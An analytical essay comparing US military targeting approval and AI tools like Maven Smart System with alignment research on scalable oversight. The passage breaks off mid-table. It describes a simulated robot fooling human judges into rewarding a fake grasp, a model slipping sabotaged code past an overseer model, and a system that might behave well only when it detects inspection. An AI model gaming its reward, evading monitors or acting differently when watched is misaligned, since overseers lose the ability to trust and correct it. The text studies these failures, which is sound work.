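# Approving military targets that reviewers cannot verify, as a case of scalable oversight

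## How targets are approved and what scalable oversight means

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack and by what means. In the United States, several offices each check a different part of the case for a proposed target before a commander approves it. Over the past few years, software has taken on much of the work that comes before those checks. It combines sensor reports, imagery and written intelligence, marks likely targets and suggests which unit could strike them. An officer then accepts or rejects the suggestion, but may not have the time or means to review the material behind it.

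Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, study a similar problem called *scalable oversight*, which is how to supervise a system whose outputs the supervisor cannot fully check. The comparison draws on the armed forces' long-established procedure for acting on uncertain claims and on alignment experiments in which somebody knows the right answer. Three terms apply to both. A nomination is a proposal to strike a particular person, object or place, together with the evidence for it. A reviewer is anyone who checks a nomination before a strike, and the approver is the reviewer who can authorize it.

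### From raw intelligence to an approved target

The American services share a rulebook called joint doctrine. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), deliberate targeting covers known targets that planners prepare for in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that come up in current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The same general standards apply to both, but a dynamic target may go forward with less detail, so the sequence is most complete for a deliberate target.

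Suppose analysts at a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run US operations in a region, see tanker trucks going in and out of a walled depot and conclude that an enemy missile force stores fuel there. Doctrine defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary", so the analysts have to establish what the depot does for the missile force. This work is called *target development*. The analysts study the missile force as a system and ask how much losing the depot would hurt it and how soon the enemy could replace the depot. They also open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the depot's location, images, function and sources, as well as planning and legal notes.

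The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allows any command, service or supporting agency to propose an entity for development in this way. A separate quality-control review then checks the folder against the required standard. The folder goes back to its makers with reasons if it falls short; otherwise the depot joins a list of candidate targets.

The next step is *vetting*, or checking whether the intelligence is right. The command routinely sends the folder to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles maps and imagery) and the National Security Agency (which handles intercepted signals). They compare nine elements of the folder, including location, function, significance and sourcing, with the intelligence they each produce. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur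 or abstain.

An agency must abstain if it has no expertise in the type of target or no intelligence against which to test the claim, and it must say so in writing. If an agency does not answer, the command's staff may not record an abstention. They must tell the commander, or whoever holds the power to validate, that no vote arrived. Agencies normally have ten working days to review a batch of about 20 candidates and must answer an expedited request within 48 hours.

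Vetting is also the one step that a commander can skip. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against skipping it in their 2016 standards because doing so may significantly raise the commander's operational risk. Two years later, in their doctrine, they described vetting as optional and meant for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use, because vetting every target would exhaust the agencies and leave too little attention for the hard cases. Even a nonconcur vote does not bind the commander. It is meant to make clear to the commander the risk and uncertainty he or she will bear.

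*Validation* determines whether striking the depot would be lawful and would serve the operation. Operations staff and lawyers handle it, whereas intelligence staff handle vetting. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of several services in one operation, has the authority to validate targets and may delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. A legal adviser gives that officer a recommendation on the law of war and on any restrictions the rules of engagement require. The depot becomes a "target" in the strict sense only after validation. It then goes on the joint target list or, if there are limits on when or how it may be struck, the restricted target list. Validation happens twice, first for planning and again for engagement.

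Separate from the target lists, the *no-strike list* names places and objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect. Hospitals and schools are standard examples, so the list is relevant to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a division of the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of educational, religious, cultural and similar sites, and the combatant commander for the region approves the list. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, so the list depends on someone knowing what a building is currently used for.

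The *collateral damage estimate* deals with the depot's surroundings. A trained analyst works through up to five levels, from an initial analysis, through closer study of the weapon and its effects, to an estimate of casualties. Commanders must apply the method when they weigh proportionality, the legal test of whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military advantage. The qualifying course lasts five days, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), with 12 hours of practical exercises in a programme of about 40. (The syllabus cites a July 2024 edition of the method, so details of the 2015 text may have changed.)

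In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first of the method's basic questions to reflect that the estimating analyst is not primarily responsible for positive identification, which means confirming that the object is what the force believes it to be. If the proposed target is a depot, the analyst estimates who might die nearby in a strike, and others are mainly responsible for confirming that it is a depot.

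Subordinate commands nominate targets from the validated lists for a given period, staff merge these requests into one ranked list, and the joint force commander approves it as the last step. Doctrine therefore has two nominations, one when somebody first proposes the depot for study and another when a subordinate command asks to strike it. Each command also sets a currency requirement for the intelligence behind its listed targets. If the intelligence no longer meets that requirement, the target should come off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. Target graphics for deliberate plans are reviewed again at least every five years, and in a crisis staff must review all the relevant ones as quickly as possible before operations begin.

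Commanders already approve targets that they have not personally verified. The raw material is handled by the analysts at the start and, where vetting takes place, by the agencies that compare the folder with their own holdings. Later reviewers mostly start from the folder's account of the depot and assess something else about it. A mistake about what the depot is can therefore pass through competent legal advice and a competent damage estimate, since neither step is meant to discover it. On the question of the target's identity, the value of the commander's approval comes mostly from work that other people did earlier.

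### Where Maven Smart System enters

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known American example in targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to apply AI to military work. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are comparable, though they differ a good deal from one another.

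*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the functions of such a system, using Maven as its baseline case. The software takes in data such as imagery, position tracks, intelligence reports, weather, logistics data and social media, and links it in one continuously updated store. It then uses that store to generate information suited to each user's job. For example, an officer who directs artillery and missile fire for a corps would see likely threats, their priority for engagement and the friendly units best placed to engage them. Once the officer decides, the software can draft and send the order in the right format.

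The software enters the approval sequence mainly at the start, where analysts used to assemble a case by hand, and again where staff match weapons to targets. It also changes who sees the assembled case first. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that its first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, was fighting the separation between intelligence and operations. By her account, he put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence side and delivering AI directly to operators, and the result was Maven Smart System, an intelligence-infused platform for operators. Joint doctrine treats vetting as an intelligence task and validation as an operational one. Manson does not claim that commands have dropped vetting, but an operator who sees a target that looks complete on the screen has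 less reason to ask an intelligence agency whether the information is right, and doctrine lets the commander decide whether anyone asks.

The published figures on scale come from different people and measure different things.

The staffing figure comes from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who draw on a 2024 analysis by their centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The ratio measures labour and doesn't show whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000. Some of the 2,000 will have been in a position to notice problems as they handled the material.

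GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports two further figures from Manson. More than 179 data feeds now flow into the system, and the number of targets it could process in a day rose from around 1,000 to 5,000 after engineers added large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Those daily figures are capacities. Nobody has reported 5,000 strikes in a day, and "process" may cover anything from a first detection to a full recommendation. For comparison, Manson told Hendrix that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, announced 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran and more than 12,000 by early April. She added that AI is not necessarily the reason for that pace. Central Command has said that it uses a variety of AI tools but has not named Maven, and the link to Maven rests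 on Manson's own reporting.

At the maximum of 5,000 targets a day, one day's output would fill 250 vetting sessions of about 20 candidates, and each session is routinely allowed ten working days. The comparison is rough, because many processed targets never become candidates and doctrine reserves vetting for the risky ones. But it does show that vetting, one of the older checks, cannot grow as fast as the software.

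Officials stress that the decision stays with people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. He also praised tools that cut hours or days of work to seconds. But Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and, in GZERO Media's retelling, found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. This is a single anecdote, and the recommendations he accepted may all have been sound, but he was in no position to know whether they were.

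### Scalable oversight

Alignment researchers have described the same difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the paper that gave scalable oversight its name, uses the example of a robot that should clean an office the way its user would want after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No user can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. It may then learn to hide the dirt. The example illustrates the general problem of how to make a system respect the parts of its objective that take too much time or effort to evaluate often.

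*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a harder problem, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. The user in the 2016 paper could judge any one result given an afternoon, while this supervisor might still get it wrong after a month. A targeting officer can face either problem. The officer may lack time to check a case that a careful person could work through, or the case may rest on a pattern in the data that no person would have found.

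The 2022 paper also used a method for studying the problem before such systems exist, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed and called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task on which the model does better than the supervisors but worse than experts, has the supervisors try to get correct answers from the model, and then scores the answers using expert knowledge. Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions they could not reliably answer alone, along with a chat assistant they knew was unreliable. The pairs did better than either the people or the assistant alone. The experimenters could measure this because they had an answer key, which an officer approving a target does not have at the moment of decision.

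The problem is urgent for AI developers because of how they train their models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out a method that many later developers adapted. A person looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, which assigns each output a score r such that

P(the judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

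They then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. The formula has no term for whether A is actually better. The score estimates what judges will approve, so it tracks quality only as far as they can recognise it. Random errors by the judges weaken the signal, which more data can repair, but if the judges err consistently in one direction, more data trains the system to follow their bias.

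OpenAI's post *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the robot approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, while still relying on people to evaluate the robot.

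Christiano and colleagues also let their judges declare two clips impossible to compare, and discarded those comparisons. This is similar to the vetting agency's duty to abstain. In both settings, forcing an answer from someone who cannot tell would make the record less reliable.

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge who cannot reliably evaluate an output alone. Decomposition splits a judgement too large to check into smaller claims that a person can check one at a time. Debate has two advisers argue for opposing answers before the judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. A critic is a person or model assigned to find reasons an output is wrong. A spot check is a thorough examination of a sample of outputs, which the supervisor uses to estimate the error rate of the rest.

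The comparison with targeting has an obvious limit. In training, one bad comparison is among thousands and the others dilute it, whereas nobody can take back a strike. But the two settings share a question that has a fairly exact form: what is a yes worth from someone who cannot check? Let g be the share of nominations that are correct. Suppose the approver says yes to a share *a* of the correct ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of approved nominations that are correct is then

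ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

Suppose 80 of 100 nominations are correct (the numbers are invented). If the approver accepts everything, the approved list is 80% correct, the same as before review. An approver who catches half of the errors and wrongly refuses nothing raises the figure to 80 in 90, or about 89%. An approver who refuses half of the nominations at random looks strict, but approves 40 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, which is still 80%. Approval makes the list more accurate only when *a* is larger than *b*, that is, when the approver has some way of telling correct nominations from wrong ones.

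## Working out what the reviewer cannot check

Four things can stop a reviewer from telling correct nominations from wrong ones. The system may have seen evidence the reviewer has not, which is an *information gap*. It may draw inferences the reviewer could not follow even with the same evidence, which is a *capability gap*. The reviewer may have the evidence and the skill but not the time. Or there may be no *ground truth* to consult, meaning no independent way to establish what was true.

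The distinction matters because a remedy for one obstacle may do nothing for another. If a commander responds to an information gap by adding reviewers, the new reviewers will lack the same information.

### Telling the obstacles apart

Suppose the software marks the walled depot as a missile-fuel store because it has linked radar tracks of tanker trucks with an intercepted message and a month-old image. The officer sees a marker, a score and perhaps a thumbnail. An ordinary analyst could understand all three pieces of evidence, but the officer faces an information gap because none of them is on the screen. *Epistemic Delegation* (Yilma Makonnen, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how such platforms filter and rank information before their users see it, and adds that outside overseers may learn that a system identified a target but not how it weighted the data streams. The article is mainly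 about legislatures, auditors and allied governments, but an officer who cannot open the underlying reports is in much the same position. The equivalent in AI development is a coding agent that has read a company's entire code base and proposes a change to a manager who reads only the summary.

A capability gap remains even when everyone has the same evidence. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, begins with an imagined case in which armoured vehicles in a valley look routine at first glance. A pattern-recognition model flags them because their spacing is too wide for defence and too irregular for attack. The soldiers can see every vehicle, but they may be unable to judge whether the spacing is abnormal if the model learned what is normal from more formations than a person could compare.

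In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) created a capability gap between AI models. One model altered a working program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on an input the model had chosen. A second model, the overseer, read the whole program with the comments removed and had to say whether it was suspicious. Only three of the overseeing models spotted one of these alterations.

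Engels and colleagues measure the gap with the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If the overseer has rating E₁ at a particular task and the system has rating E₂, then

P(the overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it one chance in eleven. These ratings are specific to the task, and greater general ability raises some of them more than others. Even with a chain of intermediate models helping, Engels and colleagues calculate that an overseer facing a system 400 points ahead in general ability succeeds 51.7% of the time when it judges a debate but only 10.0% when it looks for altered code. So the same reviewer may be able to follow one kind of machine inference but not another.

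Shortage of time is a simpler problem. An analyst might confirm the depot in half a day by going through the tracks, messages and images, but the approver has ten minutes. AI developers face this too, though they can often solve it by paying for more human labour. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, gives an example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes. Leike points out that people could have labelled every episode by hand.

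More time and access do not help if there is nothing to check against. Pfaff notes that when a model labels an object as a tank, operators can check the sensor data to see whether it is one. They cannot do this with a proposed plan or an estimate of what the enemy intends. The answer may remain in dispute even afterwards, since a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. A nomination can contain both a claim that has an answer today, such as "there is a fuel tank at this location", and a forecast, such as "losing this depot would stop the missile force for a week".

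Alignment researchers have the same difficulty when they consider delegating their work to AI. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether people can tell when such research is good enough and suggests that some parts are easier to evaluate than others. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces a fault in today's models, but no current experiment can show whether it would keep a far more capable model honest.

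A command could find out which obstacle it faces by testing reviewers on old nominations that later evidence has settled. Reviewers would first see the usual screen with no time limit. If they are more accurate than under normal conditions, they had been short of time. They would then receive the underlying reports, and further improvement would suggest an information gap. If they still do worse than the software, the likely cause is a capability gap. If no later evidence settled the old cases, the command cannot score the test and lacks ground truth.

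Reducing one obstacle can also make another worse. Opening the underlying reports gives the reviewer missing information but takes time, and Maven's data feeds can supply far more material than anyone could read.

### Which obstacle the experiments reproduce

Oversight experiments have to put the judge at a disadvantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Experimenters can create an information gap by hiding from the judge a text that the advisers have read, or they can use a judge less capable or less expert than the advisers.

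Carro and colleagues use the second design in their own experiments. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The human judges had no expertise in these fields, and the AI judges scored lower than the advisers on standard tests. The researchers acknowledge that this is a limited measure of the gap between advisers and judges, which is large for human judges and small open models but fairly small for the leading commercial models. Anyone using the results should take the design into account, because debate has helped judges more consistently when the advisers held a hidden text.

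The hidden-text design is closer to how targeting software is ordinarily used. An officer can understand a photograph or a truck's route, but the software has that evidence and the officer doesn't. The weaker-judge design fits a nomination like Pfaff's, where the evidence is visible but the inference from it is hard to follow.

But even the hidden-text design is easier than targeting, because the experimenters write their questions about the hidden text, so the text contains the answer. A targeting system's data store may be missing the decisive report or contain one that is years out of date, as happened at Minab. Neither design can reproduce the absence of ground truth, because the experimenters need an answer key to score the judges.

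### Does confirming a target cost less than finding it?

Many proposals for scalable oversight assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, a person with some assistance can supervise a system of roughly equal ability. The standard illustrations are puzzles. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check.

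Leike's essay extends the premise to sport, consumer products, employment and academic research. People who could never play chess or football professionally can usually tell who is winning, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees make the same acceptance decision 77% of the time.

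That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each rejected three in four papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement above that rate shows only that the reviewers respond to something in common, and both committees could still be wrong.

Leike himself gives exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether someone else's is genuine. Material designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary material. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. If a programmer suspects that some code is malicious and therefore cannot run it, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw. Leike returns to such exceptions in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and says that what matters is whether the premise fails for the task one is interested in. He believes it holds for alignment research.

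John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the premise is appealing because of a biased choice of examples. People who think mainly about problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, will naturally conclude that checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anybody can do this, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt, so someone who has to judge whatever program arrives has the harder job.

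Critics of this argument replied that a checker can refuse to judge a hopelessly tangled program and ask for a simpler one. They also observed that security flaws are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone else has pointed them out.

Both replies seem right, but they only partly rescue the premise. A supervisor usually wants to know that the work has no flaws, and establishing that is a different task from confirming that one flaw exists. Wentworth later wrote, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that his best guess at the root of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 preferences paper, was whether checking is generally easy. If it is, delegation is generally viable. If it isn't, the person delegating gets work that is good in the respects they can check, but not necessarily in others.

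Some of the claims involved in confirming a target are easier to evaluate than to generate, and others are not. Suppose analysts have to search images of 10,000 walled compounds for fuel tanks and spend one minute on each. The whole search takes about 167 hours, but confirming that a nominated compound contains a tank takes one minute, so this claim is clearly easier to evaluate than to generate.

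The claim that the tank belongs to the missile force takes more work to check. To confirm it independently, the reviewer has to follow the trucks, read the messages and rule out an ordinary haulage firm, repeating most of the original analyst's work. Confirming that nobody uses any part of the compound as a school or clinic may take more work than finding the tank did. No single image can establish this, although one showing children in a playground would refute it.

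The answer therefore depends on what the reviewer is confirming. Confirmation is easiest for location and visible features, and hardest for the absence of protected civilian use, where a mistake may do the most harm. Leike's caveats also apply. Enemies build decoys to mislead, and an officer cannot carry out a strike to see whether the nomination is correct, just as the programmer in his example cannot run the suspicious code.

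Even where checking a target takes less effort than finding one, an approver may still be unable to keep up with the nominations. With software, finding targets now takes very little effort, so a check that takes one-tenth of the time of the old manual search can still be much too slow for the number of nominations that arrive.

### How much time a reviewer has

Central Command announced that it had hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Suppose a headquarters receives that many nominations in 24 hours and has 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift. Together the reviewers have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each nomination. With 5,000 nominations, the number that Maven can reportedly process in a day, they have 2.9 minutes for each.

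The staffing is invented, and the figures are generous because they assume that nobody takes a break and that only one person looks at each nomination. The next table relaxes those assumptions.

| Arrangement | Minutes per review at 1,000 nominations | Minutes per review at 5,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per nomination, no breaks | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| One reviewer, two hours of each shift lost to breaks and handovers | 12.0 | 2.4 |
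| Two independent reviewers, no breaks | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Nominations are also unlikely to arrive evenly. If 500 of the 1,000 arrive within four hours, the ten people on duty have 2,400 minutes in total, or 4.8 minutes per nomination. The headquarters would need 84 reviewers at the lower volume and 417 at the higher one to give every nomination an hour.

In 14 minutes, a reviewer might compare a recent image with the building's stated function and check whether the building is on the no-strike list. In three minutes, the reviewer can probably do little more than read the summary and see whether it makes sense, which mainly tests how well the case is written.

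The headquarters can improve its reviews by dividing the time unequally. If 900 routine nominations get five minutes each, the reviewers have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. At 5,000 nominations, they could give two minutes to each of 4,900 and 46 minutes to each of the other 100. But somebody has to identify the difficult 100 first. A nomination that rests on an obsolete record may look routine, so a quick sort can leave it among those that get the least time.

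### What people do with machine advice about targets

Reviewers who cannot check a recommendation still have to decide how far to rely on it, and they can rely on it too much or too little. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's recommendations more than their accuracy warrants. It includes errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

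*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Their experiment tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

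In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds analysed and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct and this error was impossible. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, so the cadets still made the error about half as often.

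Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, which makes algorithm aversion look like a much larger problem than automation bias, but its true rate may be far lower. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and describes filtering for rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 AI-advised rounds before any filtering, and the cadets' results rest on 516. The analysis therefore appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer that matched the advice would then count as rejecting correct advice. The paper also cautions that its measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

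Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye against a guide. They left out the harder rounds because one of the three features was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice. This is a sensible way to isolate a failure to check, but it is the most important limit on applying the results to targeting, because the low rates describe people who had the means to catch the machine's mistake. An approver with an information gap lacks those means.

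The cadets were also more willing to change their answer when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. They switched in 8.5% of those rounds and in 4.6% of the others, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond reasonably to what they had been told. But the claim about testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows that cadets respond to claims about reliability, not that they can recognise a reliable system.

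Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who could not recheck whether a target was an enemy. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could study it for as long as they liked while trying to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to launch a simulated missile. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

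When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of the time even when a machine gave its verdict in a plain text box. This matters for targeting software, which also presents its output on a screen and has no face.

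Whether the participants were foolish to switch depends on what they could have known. Let *p* be the chance that the person's first answer is right and *q* the chance that the machine is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree exactly one of them is correct, and

P(the machine is right, given disagreement) = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)).

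This is above one-half whenever *q* is larger than *p*. With *p* at 65%, a machine that is 80% accurate would be right in about 68% of disagreements, and switching would be the better choice. The robot in the experiment was right only half the time overall, so it was right in 35% of disagreements. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief, switching made sense. They had no feedback to show them that the belief was wrong.

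The two experiments don't show that losing the chance to check raises automation bias from 4% to 67%. The percentages have different denominators. Kahn and colleagues counted wrong advice followed across all the rounds analysed, while Holbrook and colleagues counted every reversal after a disagreement, including reversals that corrected a mistake. The tasks, participants and advisers also differed, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model military target identification.

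The results fit the idea that people rely more on a machine when they cannot check its output, but neither experiment tested it. A direct test would give the same people the same task with and without the evidence. The harder rounds at West Point come close, but hiding a feature also makes the aircraft harder to identify.

Neither experiment measured errors of omission, which may matter a great deal in targeting. An officer who sees no warning about a nearby school may assume there is no school. Experience with good software could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

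People may also distrust the wrong part of the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could give moral guidance. One called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". A reviewer with that attitude might think hard about whether to strike a missile depot but accept without question that the building is one. This is a single remark, but it matches the usual division of work in targeting, where later reviewers assess the strike and take the target's identity from the file.

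### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Much research on scalable oversight assumes that the system may work against its supervisor. In the code experiment by Engels and colleagues, one model tried to get an alteration past the other. No public evidence shows that present targeting software deceives its users in this way. It can be wrong or out of date, and it can give a false impression of certainty, but its mistakes do not become rarer when someone is checking. A headquarters can therefore learn something about unchecked nominations from the ones it has checked, as long as conditions stay similar. A deceptive system might do well under inspection only because it can recognise an inspection.

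This advantage could disappear if developers trained targeting software on officers' approvals. The software could then learn, without any intention to deceive, to produce nominations that only look right, just as the simulated robot only appeared to grasp an object.

In war the deception comes from the enemy. The soldiers in Pfaff's example consider whether the odd formation is a feint. An enemy can plant messages, build decoys or move equipment to make a false case look well supported. If several people check the case honestly but rely on the same planted evidence, they will all confirm it. Methods designed to catch a dishonest adviser do not help much, because the adviser may be faithfully reporting what the sensors picked up. The reviewer needs evidence from a source that the enemy did not anticipate or could not control.

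An approval also has a different effect in AI training than in targeting. Carro and colleagues present debate as a way to help supervisors provide high-quality training signals, and extra judgements can reduce the effect of random errors in those signals. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. A developer can buy more judgements. A headquarters with 14.4 minutes per nomination would have to give each of eleven reviewers about 79 seconds, and their errors would not be independent because they would all be reading the same screen.

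Consistent errors are more harmful in training, because the system learns to repeat them. A mistaken strike cannot be undone, but it need not make the next nomination worse if someone discovers the mistake and corrects the record behind it.

The contrast is weaker for AI systems already in use. When an AI agent asks for permission to delete a database or send a payment, approval triggers the action immediately, and the supervisor may be unable to undo it. That supervisor resembles the targeting officer more than the people who compare outputs during training.

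## Breaking a nomination into claims that can be checked

An officer who cannot check a whole nomination may be able to check parts of it, or find colleagues who can. Alignment researchers developed this approach, called decomposition, for questions too large for any one person. It works only if the parts fit together in certain ways, and a targeting staff would also have to take that on trust.

### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

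*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a training method for tasks that no person can perform or grade alone. A person receives a large question, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person asks a smaller question, such as which design costs less, and a copy of the AI system answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person uses the smaller answers to answer the original question. The developers then train the system to predict that final answer directly, and the improved system helps the person in the next round.

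At first the system answers at random. The person can answer a few simple questions unaided, and the system learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the system's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the system also learns to answer. To reduce the person's work, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

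The person therefore never has to grade a large answer or read all the material. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, the person can look at small parts of it and keep splitting the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. This would suit an officer whose software draws on more data than anyone could read.

Related research on *factored cognition* examines whether people can do complex intellectual work together when each of them sees only a little of it. The research non-profit Ought (2020) tested this on short arguments about film reviews. Each argument was a tree in which a main claim was supported by subclaims, which were supported by further subclaims or quotations. A judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its claim was, given the statements supporting it. The judges could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because some arguments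 for false claims contained a step that looked implausible on its own.

Correct answers to the parts give a correct whole only if the parts cover everything the whole depends on, someone can answer each part, and whoever combines the answers does so properly. Christiano and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of the system does better than a single copy. A small gain is enough for them because each round of training builds on the last. An approver uses the combined answer only once, and a slightly better answer may still be wrong.

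Christiano and colleagues trained systems on five artificial problems, and the results give limited support for using the method with people. In one problem, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the system must work out where an item ends up after the rule has been applied many times. The natural way to split this question is to ask where the item is halfway through, and then where it goes from there. The systems learned almost as fast as systems trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

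The experiments were also easier than targeting because the program always received the correct answer to the basic question at the bottom of each tree, such as where the rule sends one item in one step. In targeting, the basic questions are about images, messages and informants, so their answers can be wrong too.

### One building, six claims

Suppose the software nominates a two-storey building on the edge of a town as a workshop where an enemy brigade repairs its drones. The file contains a satellite image, an intercepted message about a workshop behind the pumping station, and an informant's report that describes the same place. The approver has to decide whether the building is a lawful military target today. The next table splits that judgment into six claims.

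| Claim | Who could check it | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Location: the coordinates mark the building that the evidence describes | An imagery analyst | A recent image and a map that shows the pumping station |
| Identity: the brigade set up a drone workshop there | A signals analyst and a specialist on the brigade | The original message, the informant's record and the brigade's known workshops |
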